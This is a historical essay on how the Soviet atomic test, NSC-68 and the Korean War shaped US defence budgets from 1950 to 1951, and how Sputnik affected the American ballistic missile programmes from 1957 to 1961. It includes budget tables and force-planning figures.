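Nobody had told the group to estimate costs, but its members discussed them. Poole reports that they informally agreed on a military budget of $35 billion to $50 billion. Nitze's recollections varied. In 1953 he spoke of $50 billion for the whole security effort, a broader category than the military budget, and in 1993 he remembered about $40 billion a year for the military.

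He also gave different reasons for leaving the figures out. In the lecture he said Acheson wanted the government to settle its policy first and work out the means afterwards. *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* (Cornell University Press), quotes a franker explanation from 1953. Nitze said that if the group had named such a sum, "we never would have gotten the concurrences that we did get". Both reasons may be true, but the 1953 one is more convincing because it reflects less well on him and he gave it only three years later.

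Truman noticed the omission, and on 12 April he sent the paper to the National Security Council and asked what programmes it involved and what they would probably cost. He said he would not "buy a pig in a poke". He added the Budget Bureau and his economic advisers to the reviewers and forbade any publicity. Truman had not agreed to pay for anything, but a committee was soon working on the costs and meant to finish by 1 August. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* therefore goes too far in saying that the paper at first seemed destined for the dustbin of history.

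### The budget before the invasion

On 9 January 1950, more than three months after he announced the Soviet test, Truman asked Congress for a smaller defence budget of $13.1 billion for fiscal 1951. The three services' share was $12.3 billion, about $1.6 billion less than Congress had authorised for them the year before.

Officials had started work on that budget in March 1949, so the Soviet test may have come too late to change it much. The budget for fiscal 1952 is better evidence, because officials planned it entirely after the test. On 1 March 1950 Johnson gave the services an even lower ceiling of $12.2 billion.

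Some of the pressure for more money came from outside the administration. On 23 March Eisenhower, then president of Columbia University, said publicly that the country had disarmed as far as he could advise, and in some areas further. Six days later he told a Senate subcommittee that his guess would be an increase of up to $500 million. Truman replied that he and Eisenhower had no fundamental differences.

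Truman read NSC-68 around mid-April and then relaxed his limits on defence spending somewhat. Johnson reportedly told associates that his economy programme "was dead" and that he and the president had shaken hands on it. On 26 April Johnson asked the Senate for $300 million in authority to order aircraft and $50 million for anti-submarine work. He listed the Soviet atomic explosion first among his reasons, followed by the fall of China and a series of smaller crises. He warned that the services might need more in later years.

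This is the clearest case in which the Soviet test helped bring in money for the armed forces in general. The amount was less than 3 per cent of the budget, and the test was not the only reason for it, since Eisenhower had just made refusal awkward.

The economy programme was also still partly in effect. On 4 May Truman told reporters that the next year's defence budget would be smaller than the current one, and three weeks later he repeated that "the ceiling has been placed". On 1 June Johnson gave the Army and Navy a combined $65 million more for fiscal 1952, but the services still had less than they had requested for 1951.

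Congress was more willing to spend. The House voted on 9 May to add $383 million to the 1951 budget. About six weeks later, around the time of the invasion, a Senate subcommittee recommended raising the total to nearly $15.6 billion.

Meanwhile the committee on NSC-68 was hearing objections. The Budget Bureau attacked the paper's "neat dichotomy" between slavery and freedom and said it relied too heavily on military force. Truman's Council of Economic Advisers thought the country could afford large new programmes but doubted that Congress and the public would accept them.

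Military planners were also drawing up modest increases. On 20 June they proposed 12 Army divisions, 324 major warships and 69 Air Force wings for 1954, compared with the 10 divisions, 238 warships and 48 wings the services had at the time. Admiral Forrest Sherman, the chief of naval operations, called the proposal "unrealistically high" and offered an alternative with fewer air wings, which he said would cost $15.3 billion in 1954. The Joint Chiefs approved nearly the planners' original figures on 3 July. Poole describes this as the last planning paper that the Korean War did not affect.

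### From the invasion to NSC-68/4

American leaders assumed that Moscow had ordered or agreed to the North Korean attack. By 30 June Truman had committed American ground, sea and air forces. The first units to arrive had too few men and outdated equipment, and the North Koreans drove them south.

On 24 July Truman asked for a supplemental appropriation of $10.5 billion, and in early August he asked for another $1.2 billion, mostly for naval aircraft. He signed both into law on 27 September. He also asked for $4 billion in military aid to other countries, two months after requesting $1.2 billion for the whole year's aid programme.

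The invasion also changed what officials believed about Soviet plans. In August the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee concluded that Moscow's best period for starting a war would begin in 1951 and peak in about 1953. British intelligence officers, however, did not expect the Soviets to risk a general war before 1955. American planners had new evidence that a Communist state would openly invade a neighbour, but they knew little more than before about whether Moscow wanted a world war.

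On 1 September the Joint Chiefs raised their goals for 1954 to 18 divisions, 397 major warships and 95 air wings. NSC 68/1, a paper of 21 September, estimated the cost of these forces and called for $54 billion in new commitments by the armed forces in fiscal 1951, four times what Truman had requested in January. On 30 September Truman approved the conclusions of NSC-68 as national policy but put off approving the costs.

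By then the war was going well. General Douglas MacArthur had landed behind the North Korean lines at Inchon on 15 September, and his forces soon advanced into North Korea. Chinese troops attacked them at the end of October and then withdrew. In November the Pentagon, expecting victory, told the services to level off their buildup. The Joint Chiefs cut their manpower target for mid-1952 from 3.3 million to 2.8 million.

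Twenty-six Chinese divisions attacked on 28 November and drove MacArthur's army out of North Korea. On 1 December, Truman asked Congress for another $16.8 billion. The Joint Chiefs restored the force goals they had set in September and moved the date for reaching them from 1954 to June 1952. Truman approved these changes on 14 December in NSC-68/4 and declared a national emergency the same week.

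The first Korean shock led planners to raise their force goals, and the second mainly led them to move up the deadline. After the June invasion, they raised their goals for 1954 by half for divisions and by more than a third for air wings. After the Chinese attack, they reversed the November cuts and tried to reach the September goals two years sooner.

Truman still had no full cost estimate. In the cost table accompanying the December plan, officials left the line for the American armed forces blank for the Defence Department to fill in. Leon Keyserling, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, made his own rough estimate that all national security spending would reach a rate of about $70 billion a year in the first half of 1952, or a quarter of national output. Manufacturers would have to make 60 per cent fewer cars, but he thought Americans would still live luxuriously by the standards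 of any other country. He placed the effort about halfway between "business as usual" and a really large-scale use of the country's resources.

### The figures and why they differ

The table gives the main steps in billions of dollars, using Poole's figures. It leaves out military aid to other countries. A dash means Poole gives no separate outlay figure.

| Fiscal year | Date | Step | Appropriations and other authority to commit money | Expected outlays |
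|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 9 January 1950 | Truman's request | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| 1951 | 26 April 1950 | Johnson's addition | 0.35 | – |
| 1951 | 24 July 1950 | First supplemental request | 10.5 | – |
| 1951 | 4 August 1950 | Second supplemental request | 1.2 | – |
| 1951 | 21 September 1950 | Plan in NSC 68/1 for the armed forces | 54.0 | 28.1 |
| 1951 | 1 December 1950 | Third supplemental request | 16.8 | – |
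| 1951 | 6 January 1951 | Total voted to date | 43.0 | – |
| 1951 | 5 April 1951 | Fourth supplemental request | 6.5 | – |
| 1952 | 1 March 1950 | Johnson's ceiling for the three services | 12.2 | – |
| 1952 | 21 September 1950 | Plan in NSC 68/1 for the armed forces | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| 1952 | October 1951 | Voted for the three services | 56.4 | – |

Historians often say that the defence budget tripled, and by January 1951 Congress had voted three times what Truman originally requested for fiscal 1951. Planned outlays, which lag behind the money voted, only doubled. General Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, said that month that the Army would not feel the full effect of the increase for another eighteen months.

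The totals also depend on the cutoff date and on which programmes they include. Congress had voted $43.0 billion for fiscal 1951 by early January and $49.4 billion after the fourth supplemental. Drew's figure of $48.2 billion lies between them. In NSC 68/1, the planned commitments for 1951 were $54.0 billion for the armed forces but $69.5 billion for all security programmes, which included foreign aid, civil defence and stockpiles of raw materials.

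### Money for Korea and money for everything else

These records divide the supplementals by armed service and not by theatre of war, so we cannot tell exactly how much went to Korea and how much went elsewhere. Some of the money clearly went to the fighting. The first manpower increases, in July, were meant to bring MacArthur's units up to strength and replace his losses.

The military aid is the easiest part to separate. Of the $4 billion Truman requested in August, $3.5 billion was for Western Europe and only $0.3 billion for the Far East. American officials feared that the Soviets might attack in Europe while the United States was busy in Asia, and they wanted their allies to rearm too.

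The growth of the forces is a rougher guide. The Army had four divisions in Japan before the war and a total of eight in Japan and Korea by April 1951. It added eight divisions in all between June 1950 and June 1951, so the Far East accounts for about half of the increase. The Air Force grew from 48 wings to 87 in the same year. Fifteen of the new wings were for strategic bombing or air defence, which had little to do with Korea. The rest were tactical and transport wings, which could serve in either Korea or Europe.

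The Joint Chiefs based their September 1950 goals on plans for a general war with the Soviet Union in 1954. Their staff had allowed only four divisions, with air and naval support, for resisting local attacks such as the one in Korea. NSC 68/1 stated that the end of the Korean operation "will not appreciably affect these estimates".

In November 1950, officials expected to win the war within weeks. They cut their plans, but the reduced target of 2.8 million people in uniform was still almost twice the prewar strength. Drew writes that the Chinese attack prompted Truman to ask for the third supplemental, of $16.8 billion, and the attack may have hurried him. But Poole shows that officials had prepared the programme earlier in November, before the attack, so they planned the largest request of the year while they thought the war was nearly over.

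Congress kept funding the buildup when the fighting in Korea eased. Truce talks began in July 1951, and Secretary of Defence George Marshall, who had replaced Johnson in September 1950, worried that the public would relax. In October 1951 Congress voted the services $56.4 billion for fiscal 1952. The Air Force received $20.6 billion of this, more than the administration had requested for it.

### What was coming without Korea

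Some increase was under way before June 1950. Johnson had asked for his $350 million, and both houses of Congress were considering more. In May the State Department had proposed military aid to Western Europe averaging $2.5 billion a year, up from $1 billion. Another agency had outlined a civil defence programme that would reach $3.6 billion a year by 1954, but Truman had approved neither proposal.

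The military also wanted more money before the Soviets tested an atomic bomb. In December 1948, after the Soviets blockaded Berlin, Johnson's predecessor James Forrestal asked for a budget of $16.9 billion instead of $15 billion, and Truman turned him down. The Soviet test is therefore not needed to explain why the military wanted a few billion dollars more.

Sherman's figure of $15.3 billion for 1954 is the best guide to how large the armed forces' budget would have become without the Korean War. It was about $2 billion more than the budget of early 1950, while the corresponding increase in NSC 68/1 was about $33 billion. The Joint Chiefs wanted more air wings than Sherman did, and Acheson and Nitze were planning a public campaign for much higher spending. The campaign might have had some success, and Truman later said he had known since May that he would have to dismiss Johnson. But even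 if these pressures had tripled Sherman's increase, it would have been only about a fifth of the increase officials planned after the invasion. This is a rough estimate, and historians differ on what would have happened without the war.

The officials who had wanted the buildup did not think they could have got it without the war. Acheson later doubted that any impressive expansion would have followed "had not the Russians been stupid enough to have instigated the attack". Another State Department official said, "Thank God Korea came along." Both supported NSC-68 and were speaking in hindsight, so they might have exaggerated how hopeless their position had been. But the budget records support their account, since Truman was still promising lower spending in May.

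The invasion was partly a pretext for Acheson and Nitze, because they had wanted most of these forces before it happened. It was also a cause, because Truman and Congress would probably have refused to pay for most of them otherwise. Truman had tried to hold spending down and changed his mind because he believed the attack showed that Communist leaders would go to war, so he was not using it as a pretext.

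The Soviet test affected the budget mainly through NSC-68. The test helped prompt the review and gave the paper its deadline, so when North Korea invaded the South, the administration already had an argument for preparing to fight the Soviet Union as well as North Korea. But the test by itself had not persuaded Truman to pay for such a buildup. Nine months after announcing the test, he was still planning to spend less on the armed forces the following year.

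## Missile programme records before Sputnik, 1946 to 1957

In September 1955, two years before Sputnik, Eisenhower put the Atlas ICBM ahead of every other military research project. By mid-1957 the Air Force planned to deploy 80 intercontinental missiles, and the armed services were developing three shorter-range ballistic missiles. Sputnik therefore did not start the American missile programme. But the administration economised on it in the summer of 1957, and Eisenhower had approved only an initial force.

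### From a cancelled rocket to Atlas

American work on the ICBM began with a small project called MX-774, which the Army Air Forces gave to the aircraft company Convair in 1946 and soon cancelled. Convair launched only three rockets before the work ended in 1949, according to *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011). Convair's engineers carried on with the company's money, studying problems such as how to separate the warhead from the rocket.

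In December 1950 RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, reported that better engines and guidance had made long-range missiles feasible. According to Neufeld (1990), the Air Force's official history of its ballistic missiles, some officers dismissed this as "highly theoretical". But Congress had voted extra money after the invasion of South Korea, and on 23 January 1951 the Air Force used some of it to hire Convair for a new study, which became Atlas. The first phase lasted six months and cost $500,000. The Air Force wanted a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target half the time.

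Atlas then made slow progress for three years. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, later told Eisenhower and his advisers that long-range missiles had been given the lowest priority because their warheads were too weak and their guidance too inaccurate to compete with other weapons (National Security Council, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting*, 1960). The United States also had bombers, and bases close enough to reach Soviet targets, while the Soviets had no comparable way to reach America. Korean War spending had funded the first Atlas study, but during the war the Pentagon gave priority only to missiles that could be ready by 1954, which delayed Atlas.

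Gainor argues that weak warheads and hard engineering problems delayed the missile programme more than Air Force officers' reluctance to give up their aircraft, which several historians blamed after Sputnik. The events of 1954 support him, because the Air Force changed its mind within weeks of learning that a much lighter and more powerful warhead was on the way. Some officers did resist, however. In the early 1950s Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who ran the Air Force's research command, warned that "old fogies" would insist on keeping to "the tried and proven aircraft".

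### How hydrogen warheads made the missile practical

In 1953 the plans for Atlas still assumed a bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki, which had exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Such a bomb had to land close to its target. A hydrogen bomb could land farther away, because the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of blast damage grows as the cube root of its energy, the same rule DuBridge used in his 1949 calculation. A warhead of two million tons has 100 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb and does the same blast damage about 4.6 times as far away. If a missile with the smaller bomb had to land within 1,500 feet of its target, one with the larger bomb could miss by nearly 7,000 feet, or a little over a nautical mile, and do the same damage.

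The first American thermonuclear device, exploded in November 1952, was far too heavy for a missile, but it helped scientists understand how to get a large explosion from a warhead of limited weight. A lighter warhead needed a smaller rocket. York said that the Atlas design went from seven engines to five and then to three, and that the earlier versions would have weighed about as much as the Soviet ICBM.

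A committee chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann reported on 10 February 1954 that the first long-range missiles could be operational in five to six years, given proper management, money and priority, and if the Air Force relaxed its specifications. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) gives the dates of what followed. On 11 March Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's special assistant for research, proposed having four missiles by mid-1958 and 20 launch sites by mid-1960. On 23 March the Air Force's chief of staff agreed to relax the specifications and speed up the work. In May the Air Force gave the Atlas missile its highest development priority, and in July it opened a special office in California under Brigadier General Bernard Schriever to run the programme.

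Gardner also worried about the Soviet Union. He had supported the administration's spending cuts but, Neufeld writes, soon decided that the Communist threat mattered more. His reasons included the Korean War, intelligence reports that the Soviets led in long-range missiles, and news of their hydrogen device test in August 1953. That test was public, so the Air Force did not act in 1954 on secret evidence alone. Fear of the Soviets would have been a poor reason to hurry a missile too inaccurate to be useful, but the new warheads made Atlas worth building, and the Soviet programme made officials want it soon.

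### The Killian panel and NSC Action 1433

The Air Force's priority did not bind the rest of the government. On 14 February 1955 a panel of scientists led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, submitted a report to Eisenhower on how new technology was changing the military balance. The panel asked the National Security Council to recognise the ICBM "as a nationally supported effort of highest priority". It also recommended a missile with a range of 1,500 miles, later called an intermediate-range ballistic missile, or IRBM.

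The Atlas missile already had the Pentagon's "highest priority", but so did about 180 other projects. Bowie (1955), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*, told his superiors at the State Department that clearance procedures had seriously delayed Atlas. By one estimate, cutting through these procedures could save a year or more.

Eisenhower took the missile seriously but did not want a large force. According to the National Security Council (1955) minutes for 4 August, he said the country should develop a few missiles "as a threat, but not 1000 or more". He added that if each side could fire 1,000 a day at the other, he would want to leave for Argentina.

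Vice President Richard Nixon chaired the next discussion, on 8 September, while Eisenhower was in Denver. The National Security Council (1955) spent much of it debating whether the Defence Department should pursue the ICBM with "all practicable speed" or "all possible speed". George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, preferred "practicable", which he took to mean a sensible programme rather than a crash one. Donald Quarles, the new secretary of the Air Force, said a multi-billion-dollar programme was enough for his "conservative blood". He regarded the ICBM as a back-up to the bomber and did not expect a working one before 1959.

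Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting secretary of state, wanted an effort like the wartime atomic bomb project, even if it wasted money. He warned that nothing could do more damage to American foreign relations than a Soviet demonstration of an ICBM before the United States had one, and that allies who doubted American protection would drift into neutrality. Nixon was impressed and concluded that the country should get an experimental missile without waiting for a finished weapon, because other nations had to believe that America had one. Hoover added that the recent American announcement of plans for a satellite had helped persuade foreigners that the United States was ahead.

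The council kept "practicable", but Eisenhower replaced it. The National Security Council's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* gives the final text, which he approved on 13 September as NSC Action 1433. That text called for "maximum urgency", citing "known Soviet progress in this field", and described the ICBM as a "research and development program" of the highest priority, where the council's draft had said only "program". So Eisenhower asked for more speed than his advisers had, but limited the order to developing the missile.

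Rivalry with the Soviet Union drove this decision, and no public shock preceded it. The evidence was mostly secret and incomplete. Von Neumann told the council that nobody had evidence of a Soviet hydrogen warhead for a missile, though he thought it prudent to expect one within two or three years. A CIA official said in 1960 that the agency had begun to learn about Soviet missile tests from intercepted communications after 1954.

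Eisenhower faced some political pressure. Senators Clinton Anderson and Henry Jackson had written to him demanding a crash programme, and Arthur Flemming, the head of the Office of Defence Mobilisation, feared that the missile would become "an intensely emotional political issue". But Eisenhower refused the senators' main request because he thought an organisation like the wartime bomb project would make the work less flexible and might delay it.

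### Titan, Thor, Jupiter and Polaris

Other ballistic missiles followed quickly. Titan began early in 1955 as a set of alternative components for Atlas, in case any of the originals failed. Convair had saved weight by giving Atlas a thin metal skin that kept its shape only under internal pressure, and some engineers doubted that it would survive flight, according to Air Force/Space Digest (1964). On 27 October 1955, the Air Force contracted with the Glenn L. Martin company for a separate missile. Gardner argued that a second missile would insure against failure and that competition between the firms would save time.

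Thor and Jupiter came from the Killian panel's advice about a 1,500-mile missile. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, had pointed out that such a missile was worth more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, because the United States had bases near Soviet territory. He thought it could cancel the Soviets' advantage if they built an ICBM first. Others worried that allies might not let Americans fire missiles from their soil. The Air Force took on Thor in November 1955, and the Army developed Jupiter, which its designers at first also meant for use at sea.

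On 20 December 1955 Eisenhower gave the IRBM the same research priority as the ICBM, explaining that developing such a missile early would have a great "political and psychological impact" on the world. He and his advisers therefore understood almost two years before Sputnik that being first would matter for its own sake.

Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile, came last. By the summer of 1956, warheads had become light enough for a missile four-tenths the size of Jupiter to carry the one the Navy needed. Solid fuels were also improving, which mattered because liquid fuels were unsuitable in a submarine. The Navy left Jupiter to the Army and turned to Polaris.

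### What the priority did and did not promise

Quarles told the council in 1955 that the highest priority allowed the secretary of defence to stop any other project from interfering with the ICBM. In 1957 an admiral explained that giving Polaris the same rating would only assure "access to the needed materials", and would not cost more or produce the missile sooner. A priority rating determined which projects got scarce engineers and materials first, but not the budget or the number of missiles that the Air Force would eventually deploy.

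US government spending on missiles rose before Sputnik. According to Eisenhower's budget message for fiscal 1959, it was $1.7 billion in fiscal 1956 and $3 billion in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before the launch. These totals include anti-aircraft missiles and other short-range weapons. The Air Force planned to request $1.335 billion for its ballistic missiles alone in fiscal 1958.

The planned number of ICBMs fell, however, and the dates slipped. The table combines figures from Neufeld and Air & Space Forces Magazine.

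| Date | Planned ICBM force | To be complete by | Standing of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 1954 | 20 Atlas launch sites | Mid-1960 | Gardner's proposal |
| 28 December 1955 | 120 missiles at three bases | January 1960 | Directive for the initial force |
| 19 September 1956 | 120 missiles | March 1961 | Air Force committee found it too expensive |
| 10 November 1956 | Four Atlas and four Titan squadrons, 80 missiles | March 1961 | Air Force committee approved it in principle |
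| 5 October 1957 | Four Atlas and four Titan squadrons | October 1961 for Atlas, October 1962 for Titan | Secretary of Defence Charles Wilson approved it |

Quarles pushed through the reductions of 1956 to save money, an approach that became known as the "Poor Man's" programme. Two Air Force generals, citing NSC Action 1433, protested that it would leave the United States behind the Soviet Union by 1960. Schriever's office tried to keep all 120 missiles, but its cost estimate of $1.672 billion for fiscal 1958 was more than Quarles would accept. In November Schriever gave up 40 Atlas missiles and cut the estimate by about a fifth. The Air Force's leaders endorsed the new plan but warned that it was "as low as we dare go".

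Eisenhower was even more cautious. When the council heard the plan in January 1957, he said that the presentation should not be taken as his approval of any particular number of missiles. On 1 April he approved work towards an initial operational capability, a first force that could be used in war even while engineers were still improving the missile. This included training crews and arranging to deploy the first missiles. But he did not approve production lines beyond those needed for development, or any stock of missiles beyond the initial force. If technical problems appeared, engineers could use missiles meant for that force in tests.

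By the time of Sputnik, the United States had moved beyond research and committed itself to an early, limited missile deployment. In November 1956 the Air Force acquired part of Camp Cooke in California for its first missile base, and workers began building Atlas facilities there in May 1957. Eisenhower had left the decision about a larger force for later.

### The economies of 1957

That spring, defence spending looked likely to exceed the $36 billion budget for fiscal 1957 by about $2.4 billion. Time's *National Affairs The Squeeze* reports that Wilson responded by capping the next year's spending at $38 billion. He slowed production of the B-52 bomber and cut overtime in defence plants.

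Missiles were an obvious target for cuts. On 3 July 1957 Pentagon officials gave the National Security Council a full account of their missile programmes (National Security Council, 1957), which by then covered 41 different missiles, according to Cutler's *Briefing Note for the 353d NSC Meeting*. The government had spent $11.8 billion on missiles through fiscal 1957, and continuing every programme until 1963 would cost another $36.1 billion, or about $6 billion a year. Wilson thought the country could afford to spend a tenth of its defence budget on missiles, or $3.8 billion a year. When nobody had any more questions, Eisenhower said he guessed that everybody was "thunderstruck".

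Eisenhower asked at the same meeting whether the Pentagon held regular courts martial to decide which missiles to "execute". Quarles replied that one was just convening for Thor and Jupiter, which had similar ranges and roles. Wilson doubted the value of either. The council did not settle the priority of Polaris. Wilson had written to the president about it on 7 May but had not received an answer.

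Soon afterwards Wilson announced that he would limit spending on strategic missiles to $1 billion a year, less than the Air Force's programme alone required. That month the Pentagon's ballistic missile committee also approved cutting contractors' overtime from 13.8 per cent of all hours worked to 8 per cent by the end of the year.

Wilson put larger cuts to the National Security Council (1957) on 1 August, and Eisenhower formally approved them on 5 August. They affected each missile differently:

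- **Thor and Jupiter:** The Pentagon would combine them into one programme and stop making missiles beyond those needed for tests. A committee would recommend a single design by 1 October. Contractors could work overtime only for flight tests and emergencies.
- **Titan:** It lost some of its priority, in order to make "substantial economies".
- **Atlas:** It kept the highest priority, but officials would look for savings in its factories, schedules and overtime.

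Wilson admitted that the cuts might "depart" from NSC Action 1433, which required him to explore alternative ways of building an ICBM, and asked for Eisenhower's explicit approval. Robert Cutler, the president's assistant for national security, reminded the meeting that Eisenhower had stressed the psychological value of getting missiles quickly. Eisenhower approved the cuts anyway. He thought progress depended less on overtime than on solving technical problems, and he had already opposed buying parts for production missiles before anyone knew the missiles would work.

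He had some reason for this, since Thor had failed all three of its flight tests by then and the only Atlas launched so far had lost power within half a minute. Wilson complained that the country had a "mess" of Thor and Jupiter missiles. Eisenhower replied that they would not be a mess if they worked. The council accepted some delay to the IRBM but did not expect it to be significant, because deploying a finished missile would take a long time anyway. Nobody at the meeting estimated how much later Titan would be.

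These measures suggest that not everything America built after Sputnik was already on the way. The plan of December 1955 called for 120 missiles in 1960, but the 1957 plan called for only 80, with the last due in October 1962. The 1957 plan is the better guide to what would have happened without Sputnik, because it reflects what the administration was then willing to pay for. Even that plan may overstate how many Titans would have been deployed, since Titan had just lost priority and was the easiest ICBM to drop. Atlas, however, had kept its priority through two years of cost-cutting, and the Pentagon would very probably have deployed some Atlas missiles around 1960.

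The spending cuts also continued after the first news of a Soviet ICBM. At the meeting on 1 August, Allen Dulles reported no dramatic developments in the Soviet missile programme. The Soviets announced the R-7's flight on 26 August. On 3 September, Air Force headquarters limited research spending on its reconnaissance satellite to $10 million for the fiscal year, down from earlier guidance of $35 million, according to records released by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency. In the week of Sputnik, Time's *The Budget Bumping the Ceiling* reported that the Pentagon was ordering "an immediate, continuing and sharp curtailment" of overtime and reducing its payments to major contractors.

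Officials had almost six weeks to react to the Soviet missile before most of the public noticed it, and they kept making cuts during that time. Six weeks is little time to change a budget, and some officials may have doubted the Soviet announcement. The committee on Thor and Jupiter had missed its deadline and was still deadlocked. On 10 October, six days after Sputnik, the Pentagon's missile director, William Holaday, told the council he could not yet choose between the two missiles. Eisenhower agreed to keep both.

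## Missile programme records after Sputnik, 1957 to 1961

Within four months of Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration raised its planned ICBM force from 80 missiles to 130, doubled the planned number of intermediate-range missiles and brought the first Polaris submarine forward to 1960. Much of this reversed savings made in 1956 and 1957. The defence budget rose by only about 5 per cent, and Eisenhower refused most of what his critics wanted. The largest missile increases came under President John Kennedy from 1961, as evidence for a Soviet lead was disappearing.

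### The missile plans before and after

Early in 1958 the Pentagon's missile director, Holaday, briefed the president on each programme. His *Presentation on the U.S. Ballistic Missiles Program at the 353d NSC Meeting* gives the new numbers and dates. The table compares them with the plans just before Sputnik and with the position in 1961.

| Programme | Just before Sputnik | Early 1958 | 1961 | Change after Sputnik |
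|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 4 squadrons by October 1961 | 9 squadrons, 5 of them by June 1961 | 13 squadrons planned | Mostly resumed after a cut, partly enlarged |
| Titan | 4 squadrons by October 1962, at reduced priority | 4 squadrons by July 1962 | 12 squadrons planned | Priority resumed, dates brought forward, enlarged later |
| Thor and Jupiter | 60 missiles of one design | 120 missiles of both designs by March 1960 | 60 Thors in Britain, 45 Jupiters for Italy and Turkey | Resumed and enlarged |
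| Polaris | First submarine in about 1963 | First submarine in October 1960, 3 by July 1961 | 29 submarines planned | Brought forward, enlarged later |
| Minuteman | Development not yet approved | Development approved in February | Test flights and first base under construction | New |
| Bombers | Alert and dispersal at an early stage | More money for both | Half the force to be on alert | Brought forward |

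Four of the five Atlas squadrons added after Sputnik replaced the four that Quarles had cut in 1956, though the force seems to have more than doubled. The 13 Atlas and Titan squadrons, with ten missiles each, made up the 130 ICBMs listed in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, from January 1958. That was only ten more than the Air Force had planned in December 1955, but the original 120 were due by January 1960 and the 130 more than three years later, by the middle of 1963.

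The new money did little to speed up the first Atlas missiles. Holaday told Eisenhower that Atlas research and development was unchanged because it was already "progressing as rapidly as possible". The first three missiles went on alert on 31 October 1959, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009). That was within the five to six years von Neumann's committee had predicted in 1954. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who advised the White House on missiles, expected the other programmes to do about as well. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, he credited technical progress with keeping every major missile on or close to its original schedule.

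The later Atlas squadrons did gain time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force had three squadrons in service by the end of March 1961, as well as launchers at its California base. The November 1956 plan had called for the first four squadrons by that same month, but spending cuts had pushed the date back to October. The acceleration after Sputnik therefore made up roughly the time lost to the cuts, though with fewer missiles than the 40 originally planned.

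Of the two early ICBMs, Titan is the one whose survival may have depended on Sputnik. Eisenhower was still uneasy about Titan in November 1957. He complained that he had understood the Pentagon would develop both missiles only far enough to pick the better one, according to minutes posted by the human rights group ICAAD. Neil McElroy, who had replaced Wilson as secretary of defence, answered that they might keep both. Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* shows that by January Titan was back on the list of top-priority programmes, along with Polaris, missile defence and some satellites. The first Titan squadron still arrived ten months late, in May 1962. By then the Pentagon had ordered three times as many squadrons as it had planned in 1957.

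The decision to produce both Thor and Jupiter had little military logic. York later told Eisenhower at a meeting that the two missiles were "practically the same" (National Security Council, 1960). Eisenhower recalled at the same meeting that the secretary of defence was supposed to choose between them within six months but had then asked for another year. On 27 November 1957 the Pentagon ordered both missiles deployed, with the first units to be ready by December 1958.

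Five days earlier, McElroy had told the council that having a squadron ready by the end of 1958 would help the morale of America's allies before a NATO meeting in December. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to promise the alliance a squadron by the end of 1959, but doubted that the Europeans could receive one before the middle of that year. Eisenhower remarked that the elaborate launch sites would make prime targets (National Security Council (1957)). He had accepted a delay to these missiles in August to save money, but by November he was paying for twice as many, largely to reassure people, so Sputnik very probably caused the increase.

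### Polaris, Minuteman and the bombers

Holaday said the December decision to speed up Polaris followed from the Navy's successful tests in 1957 of large solid-fuel motors, parts of the guidance system, and a way of ejecting the missile with gas. These tests made a faster schedule possible, but they do not alone explain the timing, because Wilson's question about Polaris's priority had gone unanswered that summer.

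Lehman credits the response to Sputnik with putting missile submarines on patrol in 1960 instead of 1965. The Navy managed this by cutting in two an attack submarine already under construction and inserting a section with 16 missile tubes. But his 1965 date is for a submarine designed from scratch, and the Navy was already aiming for about 1963 before Sputnik, so the gain was closer to two or three years than to five. On 30 January 1958 the Navy asked for six submarines beyond the three already authorised and for about $1.2 billion to pay for the faster programme, according to a document at the National Security Archive. Requests from all the services came to about $6 billion.

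Minuteman was the only new long-range missile of these months. It burned solid fuel, so crews could keep it ready in an underground silo without fuelling it before launch. The Air Force received permission to develop it on 27 February 1958, less than five months after Sputnik. York credited progress with solid fuels, which is plausible because the same progress had already made Polaris possible in 1956. The Air Force would probably have built something like Minuteman without Sputnik, though perhaps not so soon.

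The bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC) were still the main American nuclear force. An alert meant keeping some of them armed and ready to take off within minutes, and dispersal meant spreading them over more airfields, so that a surprise attack could not destroy most of them on the ground. SAC had an alert plan before Sputnik, and the extra money helped it carry out the plan sooner.

### What the extra money bought

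On 22 November McElroy's officials presented the defence budget for fiscal 1959. They had started from a limit of $38 billion and then added $2.14 billion for the most urgent items. These were the additions:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Pay increases for military and civilian staff | 0.70 |
| Faster work on ballistic missiles | 0.57 |
| Bomber alert and dispersal | 0.18 |
| Anti-submarine warfare | 0.15 |
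| Research and development | 0.14 |
| Reorganised Army divisions | 0.13 |
| Detection of missile attacks | 0.10 |
| Satellites and space | 0.10 |
| Keeping units that would otherwise have gone | 0.07 |

A third of the increase was for pay. Missiles, bomber readiness, missile detection and space, the subjects Sputnik had put in the newspapers, accounted for $950 million, or 44 per cent. Treating the whole increase as a response to Sputnik would therefore overestimate that response by a factor of two.

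Officials also wanted $411 million more for fiscal 1958, which was already under way, and thought they could find half of it in existing funds. In January 1958 Eisenhower requested a much larger supplemental of about $1.3 billion for the same fiscal year, mostly for missiles, bomber dispersal and warning systems, and Congress passed it in February. By Holaday's figures the five missile programmes now needed $2.22 billion in fiscal 1958 and $2.02 billion in fiscal 1959. Because these spending commitments fell after the first year, they look more like orders placed early than the start of a steadily growing programme.

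*Sputnik and the Race for Space* puts the total increase in the defence budget at about $2 billion. In the second half of 1950, after the invasion of South Korea, Truman had asked for more than fourteen times as much.

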